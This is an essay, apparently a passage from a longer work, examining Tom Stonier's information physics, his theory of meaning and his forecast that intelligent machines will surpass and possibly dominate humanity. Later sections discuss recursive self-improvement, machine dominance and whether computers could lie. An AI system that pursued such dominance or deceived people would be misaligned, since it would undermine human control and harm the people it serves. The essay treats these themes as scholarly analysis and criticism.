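Janus listed his candidates, which included phonons, which are units of vibration in a crystal; holes, which are gaps left by electrons; and excitons, in which an electron pairs up with the hole it has left. All are real in the sense that physicists can measure their effects. But physicists already explain them as the joint behaviour of ordinary atoms and electrons, so they are no evidence for a new particle. They also carry energy. Under the equations of relativity, a free particle with no mass and no momentum would have none, and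 it is hard to see how anyone could detect it.

Boloshin and Herzenstein (1993), in *Information Physics. Hopes and Weak Points*, argued that parts of the 1990 book contradict basic physical laws and that information needs no special carrier like the infon. A more recent conjecture, by contrast, holds that stored information has mass, which would make a full hard drive very slightly heavier than an empty one. *A proposed experimental test for the mass-energy-information equivalence principle* (AIP, 2022) describes a way to test it. A positive result would do little to support Stonier's theory, since his infons had no mass.

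The mathematician Keith Devlin also used the word "infon" in *Logic and Information* (1991), but for something quite different. His infon is an abstract item of information, such as the fact that a certain cat is on a certain mat at noon. It is a tool for reasoning about what people can learn from a situation, not a physical particle. Devlin developed the idea independently, so evidence about one kind of infon has no bearing on the other.

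### Where meaning comes from

Stonier held that information can exist without meaning, so he had to explain where meaning comes from. In *Information and Meaning* (1997), the last book of a trilogy, he proposed that meaning arises when a receiver processes information. The text of the Arabic book, for example, is the same for every reader, but only some readers can process it.

For human beings, the receiver is a brain, and Stonier called its processing of a message "semantic metabolism". He compared it to the way a cell takes in a molecule, breaks it down and uses the pieces for energy or to build its own parts. Suppose two people on a platform hear that the last train has gone. One lives across the road and the other lives forty miles away. Both hear the same words, but each combines them with different memories and plans, so only the person who lives far away starts looking for a hotel.

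Stonier offered the comparison with metabolism as an alternative to the usual picture of the brain as a computer. Marijuán found the comparison "very rich" but thought the book as a whole premature. He complained that the book cited little neuroscience and relied too much on analogy. Stonier admitted that he had left out many relevant works, but defended analogy as a way to discover and teach things. He also expected scientists to understand the brain very well within another decade, which was far too optimistic. The metabolism comparison is a helpful picture, but it is hard to test because it does not specify which cells do what.

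Søren Brier, a Danish scholar of semiotics (the study of signs), had a more basic objection. He drew on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a sign always stands for something to an interpreter. In *The Cybersemiotic Model of Communication* (2003), Brier examined the limits of "pan-informational" theories, which treat information as basic to everything. Stonier's theory is a clear example. In a later chapter, *The transdisciplinary view of information theory from a cybersemiotic perspective*, he criticised attempts to build one science of information, from physics to the humanities, without a concept of meaning. He thought such theories get in the way of a proper account of experience, such as what it is like to see red.

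Stonier did have a concept of meaning, and it included a receiver. But a thermostat also receives a signal and acts on it, and few people would say that the temperature means anything to it. Stonier may have been willing to say that it does, since he applied the idea of meaning to single cells as well as to brains. He would still have to explain why some receivers have experiences and others apparently do not, and processing alone doesn't explain that. Brier's objection is strongest on this point, and much weaker against the modest claim that patterns exist without anyone to interpret them.

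Later writers have found that claim the most useful part of the theory. Morán-Reyes (2015), in *Contribution to the ontological status of information*, proposed a framework for library and information science based on Stonier's theory. Brier wrote in a 1999 message of condolence to Stonier's widow that he and Stonier had disagreed "very much scientifically" but that he still used Stonier's books.

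Others reject the physical claim altogether. IAI News' *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken* (2026) attributes such claims to a "thermodynamic myth". Dinneen and Brauner, in *Information-not-thing*, argued that information is abstract, using the distinction between a type and its tokens. The word "noon" is one type, and each printed or spoken instance of it is a token. On this view, Stonier's engraved stone is only one copy of its inscription, which would survive in a photograph even if someone ground the stone to dust.

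## Machine intelligence as a stage of evolution

Stonier thought that evolution would continue beyond human beings and that its next stage would be intelligent machines. He came to this idea from human prehistory rather than from computing. Stonier (1980) began *The Natural History of Humanity* with the groups our ancestors lived in before they were human. He thought a society's relationship with its environment was the most basic one, because pressures from the environment had shaped the society. Stonier (1981) was a 32-page article with the same title in the *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies*. The first version had appeared in an economics journal, so the move is weak evidence that he now saw computers as part of the same history.

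In his 1984 article for *Creative Computing*, Stonier compared the computer with four earlier revolutions, each older than the last: industry, farming, the first use of weapons by our pre-human ancestors, and the origin of life. He chose weapons because they changed our ancestors' behaviour before their bodies changed, and he thought such new behaviour opened the way for new evolution. Life began when complex molecules started to copy themselves, and he suggested that thinking machines within human society might begin a similar step "from Life to Intelligence".

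He wrote more confidently after that. In "Machine intelligence and the long-term future of the human species", a 1988 article in *AI & Society*, he argued that machine intelligence, unlike the human brain, has no theoretical limit and would very likely overtake the brain within our children's lifetime. In *Beyond Information*, Stonier (1992) dropped the question mark from the comparison with the origin of life and called machine intelligence the most important development on the planet since then. Unlike the articles, the book also defined intelligence and traced its history from long before brains existed.

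### What counts as intelligent

Stonier defined a system as intelligent to the extent that it responds to its environment in ways that help it survive, reproduce or, if it has goals, reach them. He treated intelligence as a spectrum and called its lowest part "proto-intelligence".

Crystals belong there because a chipped crystal in the right solution can grow back, and its surface acts as a template for the next layer, which gives it a faint version of both survival and reproduction. Stonier also discussed the theory that life began with clay minerals, which would make crystals our distant predecessors. But a crystal grows wherever the chemistry allows, whether or not growing there helps it to last, so describing this as intelligence seems to add nothing to the chemical explanation.

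Plants do much better. One of Stonier's cases was the Venus flytrap, which normally closes only if something touches its trigger hairs twice within about 20 seconds. This stops it from wasting energy on a raindrop. The plant has no nervous system, yet it registers the first touch, keeps a trace of it briefly and responds when a second follows.

An ant colony shows what Stonier meant by collective intelligence, which is problem-solving by a group that no single member could do alone. Suppose two paths lead from a nest to the same food. Ants lay scent as they walk, and those on the shorter path get back sooner, so scent builds up faster there and attracts more ants. Before long most of the colony is using the shorter path, although no ant has compared the two. (The example is a standard one and not necessarily his.)

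Machines fit the definition less well. A thermostat does nothing to survive or reproduce, and its only goal is the temperature a person has set. Stonier (1997), in *Machine and Electronic Intelligence*, went back to the thermostat and to the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning weights that closes the valve when the engine runs too fast. He wanted to find the point at which such devices give way to ones "which might be considered intelligent", and then asked whether a house could learn.

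Learning is a sensible place to draw the line between intelligent and unintelligent systems. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of course notes from Temple University, treats intelligence as a matter of degree but says that there is still a boundary to draw, and that a definition can be too wide as well as too narrow. The notes class a system as unintelligent if its responses are fixed, however capable it may be. By this standard an ordinary thermostat is unintelligent, while a heating system that detected when the family went out and changed its schedule to match would have some claim to intelligence.

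A chess computer is the most awkward case. Stonier wrote about Deep Thought in 1992 and about its successor, Deep Blue, in 1997, the year it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Such a machine plays better than almost anyone alive, but it does nothing to keep itself running or make copies of itself, so it qualifies as intelligent only through the goal of winning, which its programmers gave it. A computer virus survives and reproduces very well. Stonier seems to have accepted that a virus therefore qualifies, because *Beyond Information* has a section headed "Computer Viruses: True Artificial Intelligence".

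Stonier's definition of intelligence is too broad to tell us which things are intelligent in the usual sense. It is better suited to his evolutionary history, because it lets him look for the beginnings of intelligence in simple systems without supposing that it appeared all at once in the human brain. It also avoids the opposite mistake of defining intelligence as something only people have, which would rule out intelligent machines in advance.

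Stonier's argument runs into trouble when he turns from history to prediction, because saying that machines will surpass people requires a single scale of intelligence that ranks both. Survival, reproduction and success at goals don't form such a scale. Bacteria reproduce far faster than people do, and a couple who use contraception achieve a goal by reproducing less. Unless we know how much each measure counts, we can't say which system is more intelligent overall. The claim that machines will outdo people at every mental task is a better version of his forecast because it doesn't need this scale.

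### From arithmetic to everything

That version is close to what Stonier argued in 1984. His case has four steps:

1. Computers already do some mental work, such as mathematics, far better than people.
2. As we learn how the human mind handles information, we will be able to give computers its other abilities too, including the ability to deal with economic problems, human relations and emotions.
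3. Computers already help to design the next generation of computers, which no steam engine ever did for steam engines.
4. Machines will therefore become more intelligent than people, and may eventually reproduce without human help.

He allowed "decades, centuries, or if need be, millenia" for this. That makes the forecast very hard to refute, because slow progress over a decade or even a century is no evidence against it. A critic would have to show that a permanent barrier exists, and Stonier's best point is that nobody had found one. Human brains are physical and can think, so it would be surprising if no other physical thing ever could.

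The move from single abilities to all of them is much less secure. Arithmetic was the easiest place to start because people had already written down exact rules for it. Nobody has comparable rules for calming an angry colleague or deciding which research problem is worth ten years of work. Success on tasks with clear rules is only weak evidence about tasks without them. Stonier knew that computers' abilities were uneven, and in 1992 he compared the computer to an idiot savant, the old term for someone with one extraordinary talent and severe limitations elsewhere.

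The abilities also have to be combined, but Stonier wrote as if covering them one after another would be enough. A person who is good at arithmetic and at reading faces can notice during a negotiation that the other side dislikes a price, and recalculate. Two machines with one of these abilities each cannot do this unless something connects them and determines which ability the situation requires.

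Stonier saw the study of the mind as the route to machine intelligence, but it turned out to be partly unnecessary. The language models of the 2020s acquired a wide range of abilities through training on huge amounts of text, although scientists still understand the brain only in part. Because progress did not have to wait for neuroscience, his conclusion was more right than his argument for it, which was wrong in one step.

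In his favourite comparison, Stonier said that dismissing self-replicating thinking machines was like looking at an aeroplane in 1910 and declaring that it would never reach the moon. But people got to the moon in rockets, which carry their own oxygen and need no air to hold them up, and no aeroplane has ever made the trip. The comparison shows why it is risky to say "never", but it gives little reason to expect that improving the machines we already have will be enough. In *Beyond Information* (1992), Stonier gave special attention to a more promising approach, neural networks. These computer systems are loosely modelled on nerve cells and learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

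Stonier's claim about computers designing computers resembles an older idea. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace that idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. Each improvement would help them find the next, and they would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Stonier's version is weaker and was easier to defend in 1984. A program that checks a chip's wiring helps to design a computer, as a slide rule once did, but the important question is how much of the work still needs a person. If the slowest part of designing a better machine is having the idea for it, faster checking will not help much, and Good's cycle of self-improvement will start only when machines supply the ideas as well.

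### How long people would stay ahead

*Beyond Information* has a section on why computers will become smarter than people, followed by one on why human intelligence will stay ahead for some time. In the second, Stonier discussed theories of learning, educational technology, sleep and Alzheimer's disease. These subjects suggest that he expected people to become more intelligent too, through better teaching and better care of the brain, which would fit his faith in education.

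At this point in the book he also brought in collective intelligence, which may be the stronger reason. A machine that outdoes any one physicist still has to outdo the whole field of physics, with its libraries, laboratories and thousands of people checking one another's work. Stonier's *Information Technology, Collective Intelligence and the Evolution of Human Societies* (1992) illustrated this with two discoveries. Conrad Roentgen found X-rays in the 1890s while working alone, and was the sole author of the paper. In the 1980s, 135 authors from 14 institutions signed the report that gave clear evidence for the W-boson, a particle involved in radioactive decay. They relied on hundreds of people at CERN, the European laboratory where they worked, and thousands more elsewhere.

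The contrast is a little too sharp. Roentgen used equipment that others had invented and ideas he had read in journals, so he too was part of a collective. A long list of authors shows how much labour an experiment took, which is not quite the same as how intelligent the group was. Stonier was right, though, that no single person could have found the W-boson.

None of these advantages could last if machines kept improving at the rate he expected. Goodman quoted him as saying that computer power had grown roughly tenfold every six or seven years for more than 30 years, and that early in the next century it would be about 1,000 times that of "today's machines". The arithmetic is correct. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold ones, which take 18 to 21 years:

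10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, and 3 × 6 = 18 or 3 × 7 = 21

This amounts to doubling every 1.8 to 2.1 years, close to the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Whether "early in the next century" was right depends on when he said it, and Goodman gave no date. The thousandfold increase would come between 2003 and 2006 if counted from 1985, and between 2017 and 2020 if counted from 1999.

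No school system improves tenfold in seven years, so a human lead that depended on education would only be temporary. But the figure measures computing power, and Stonier's forecast was about intelligence. A thermostat that ran a thousand times faster would not heat a house any better. Computing power turned out to matter so much because it made it possible to train much larger neural networks, but nobody in the 1980s or 1990s could have predicted from the growth rate alone when a machine would be able to do any particular task.

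### Merging with the machines

Stonier expected machines to change people rather than simply replace them. In *Beyond Information*, he wrote that machine intelligence would lead the human species into a form that "we would not recognise as 'human'". Goodman reported Stonier's conclusion that computers were already contributing to a biological change in human beings.

He thought the merger would take place both in individuals and in humanity as a whole. For individuals, he discussed pocket computers and the emotional attachment people might form to them, which is easy to recognise in anyone who panics at losing a phone. He also discussed "alter ego" computers, which led him to the subject of death and immortality. A computer that had recorded a woman's habits and opinions for 50 years might answer letters exactly as she would have done, and her family might find this comforting after her death,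 but it wouldn't follow that she was still alive.

For humanity as a whole, he expected a "global brain" to grow out of the world's communication networks. Heylighen's history of the idea, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, shows that many people had similar ideas before Stonier. In the 1930s the novelist H. G. Wells wanted a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia open to everyone. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who studied fossils, believed that evolution was wrapping the planet in a "noosphere", a layer of shared thought in which humanity would reach spiritual union. The physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982. Stonier owed most to Teilhard, and *Beyond Information* ends with a tribute to him.

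Heylighen thought Teilhard's side of this tradition did not answer the main question of how and why a new level of organisation would emerge. Some later writers pointed out that a brain has about ten billion nerve cells (the modern estimate is nearer 86 billion) and that the Earth would soon have about ten billion people. He dismissed this as a coarse analogy. Connecting ten billion people by telephone could lead to conflict as easily as to collective thought.

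A better answer would resemble our explanation of Stonier's ants. We can explain why a colony finds the shorter path because we know what each ant does and how the scent adds up. Wikipedia is a fairly close human equivalent, since anyone who spots a mistake can correct it and the correction stays for the next reader. Heylighen thought it was approaching the world memory that Wells had wanted, but was still far from a brain that acts for itself. Nobody has an explanation of how the whole planet will think that is as good as the one for the ants.

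### Computers that love and computers that hurt

*Beyond Information* also has sections on whether computers could lie, whether they could feel pain, and why they would need a limbic system, the part of the brain most closely linked with emotion and motivation. One section is called "A Plea for Loving Computers". Stonier discussed the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, alongside the principle that animals seek pleasure and avoid pain. These are different ways to make a machine behave well, because something like an emotion would make it want to do the right thing even in cases that no rule covers.

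Pain has a use in a machine that learns. If a robot burns its gripper, a strong negative signal can weaken the connections that led it to reach for the stove. But the signal can do this without the robot feeling anything. Stonier also considered Oscar, an imaginary machine devised by the philosopher John Pollock, with sensors for damage and further sensors that monitor its own states. Adding sensors makes Oscar's behaviour more like ours. It is unclear whether they also give him any experience, a problem Stonier left open in his account of meaning. If they do, engineers who build pain into machines bear some moral responsibility for that pain.

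### Danger or progress

In 1984, Stonier expected many people to hear his forecast and "shrink from this possibility in horror". He called it a blow to our ego at least as bad as learning that we are descended from animals. He saw no reason to hurry, but he thought stopping would be just as mistaken, because technology had steadily improved human life even though, like fire, it had always been a threat as well as a blessing. He ended by quoting the computer writer Chris Evans, who said that the alternative to pursuing knowledge was "to live with the insects in the dust".

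This answer is surprisingly thin, given that Stonier had spent years describing what one bomb would do to New York. There are many courses between full speed and living in the dust, including the slow one he had just recommended. Past technology is also less reassuring than he made it sound, because a fire or a steam engine could not make plans of its own. In the same article, Stonier wrote that throughout history those who used new technology most skilfully had come to dominate everyone else. That is a good reason to worry, because it suggests that machines would dominate people if they became better at using technology, a possibility he did not discuss there.

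By 1992 Stonier was writing more about the risks. He quoted two writers, Forsyth and Naylor, who thought humanity had opened two Pandora's boxes, genetic engineering and knowledge engineering, and had probably let out "the seeds of our successors". He also worried about reliability, since machine intelligence had already entered defence and military planning. He wanted a proper science of artificial intelligence to make such systems dependable, and he hoped they would help prevent disasters like Chernobyl by reducing human error. Even so, the book's last chapter has a section called "The Super-Intelligence Imperative", a title that implies we ought to pursue superintelligence. On balance he treated the rise of machine intelligence as progress that needed care.

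Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, warned that programs which seem to have common sense may lead the public to greatly overestimate their ability to reason (Boden, 2007). Her article, *Artificial Intelligence*, first came out in 1987, and Stonier cited it. She wanted people to know the limits of even the most impressive programs and to remain responsible for decisions. She would have wanted someone to check the machines that Stonier hoped would correct human error at a power station.

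Stonier thought intelligent machines would humble us, while Boden argued that trying to build them could increase our respect for the power and complexity of the human mind. Both can be right, since people who have tried to program a robot to fold laundry tend to gain respect for the human ability to do it, and they would still be humbled if the robot eventually did it better.

Stonier and Boden disagreed most about how much choice we have. Stonier called the process irreversible. In a 1990 essay quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Margaret A. Boden*, Boden called artificial intelligence "ambivalent" and said that its results would depend largely on social and political factors, which human choice and public opinion could influence. Her argument was stronger, because even if nobody can uninvent the technology, governments and companies can still decide where to use it and how fast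 to go. Stonier himself implied this when he said there was no need to hurry.

Boden was less persuasive on the forecast itself. Asked by an interviewer when machines would take over the planet, Boden (2018) replied in *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* that people talked "a whole lot of nonsense" about AI, and pointed to at least half a dozen waves of hype in 50 years. That is a fair reason to distrust anyone who names a date, but it counts for much less against Stonier, whose forecast allowed for a thousand years.

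Stonier's prediction may come true sooner than that. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), in "Q3.5 Timelines Update", expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. It bases this mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, a much stronger form of Stonier's point about computers helping to design computers. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the step from some abilities to all of them is still the weakest part of Stonier's argument.
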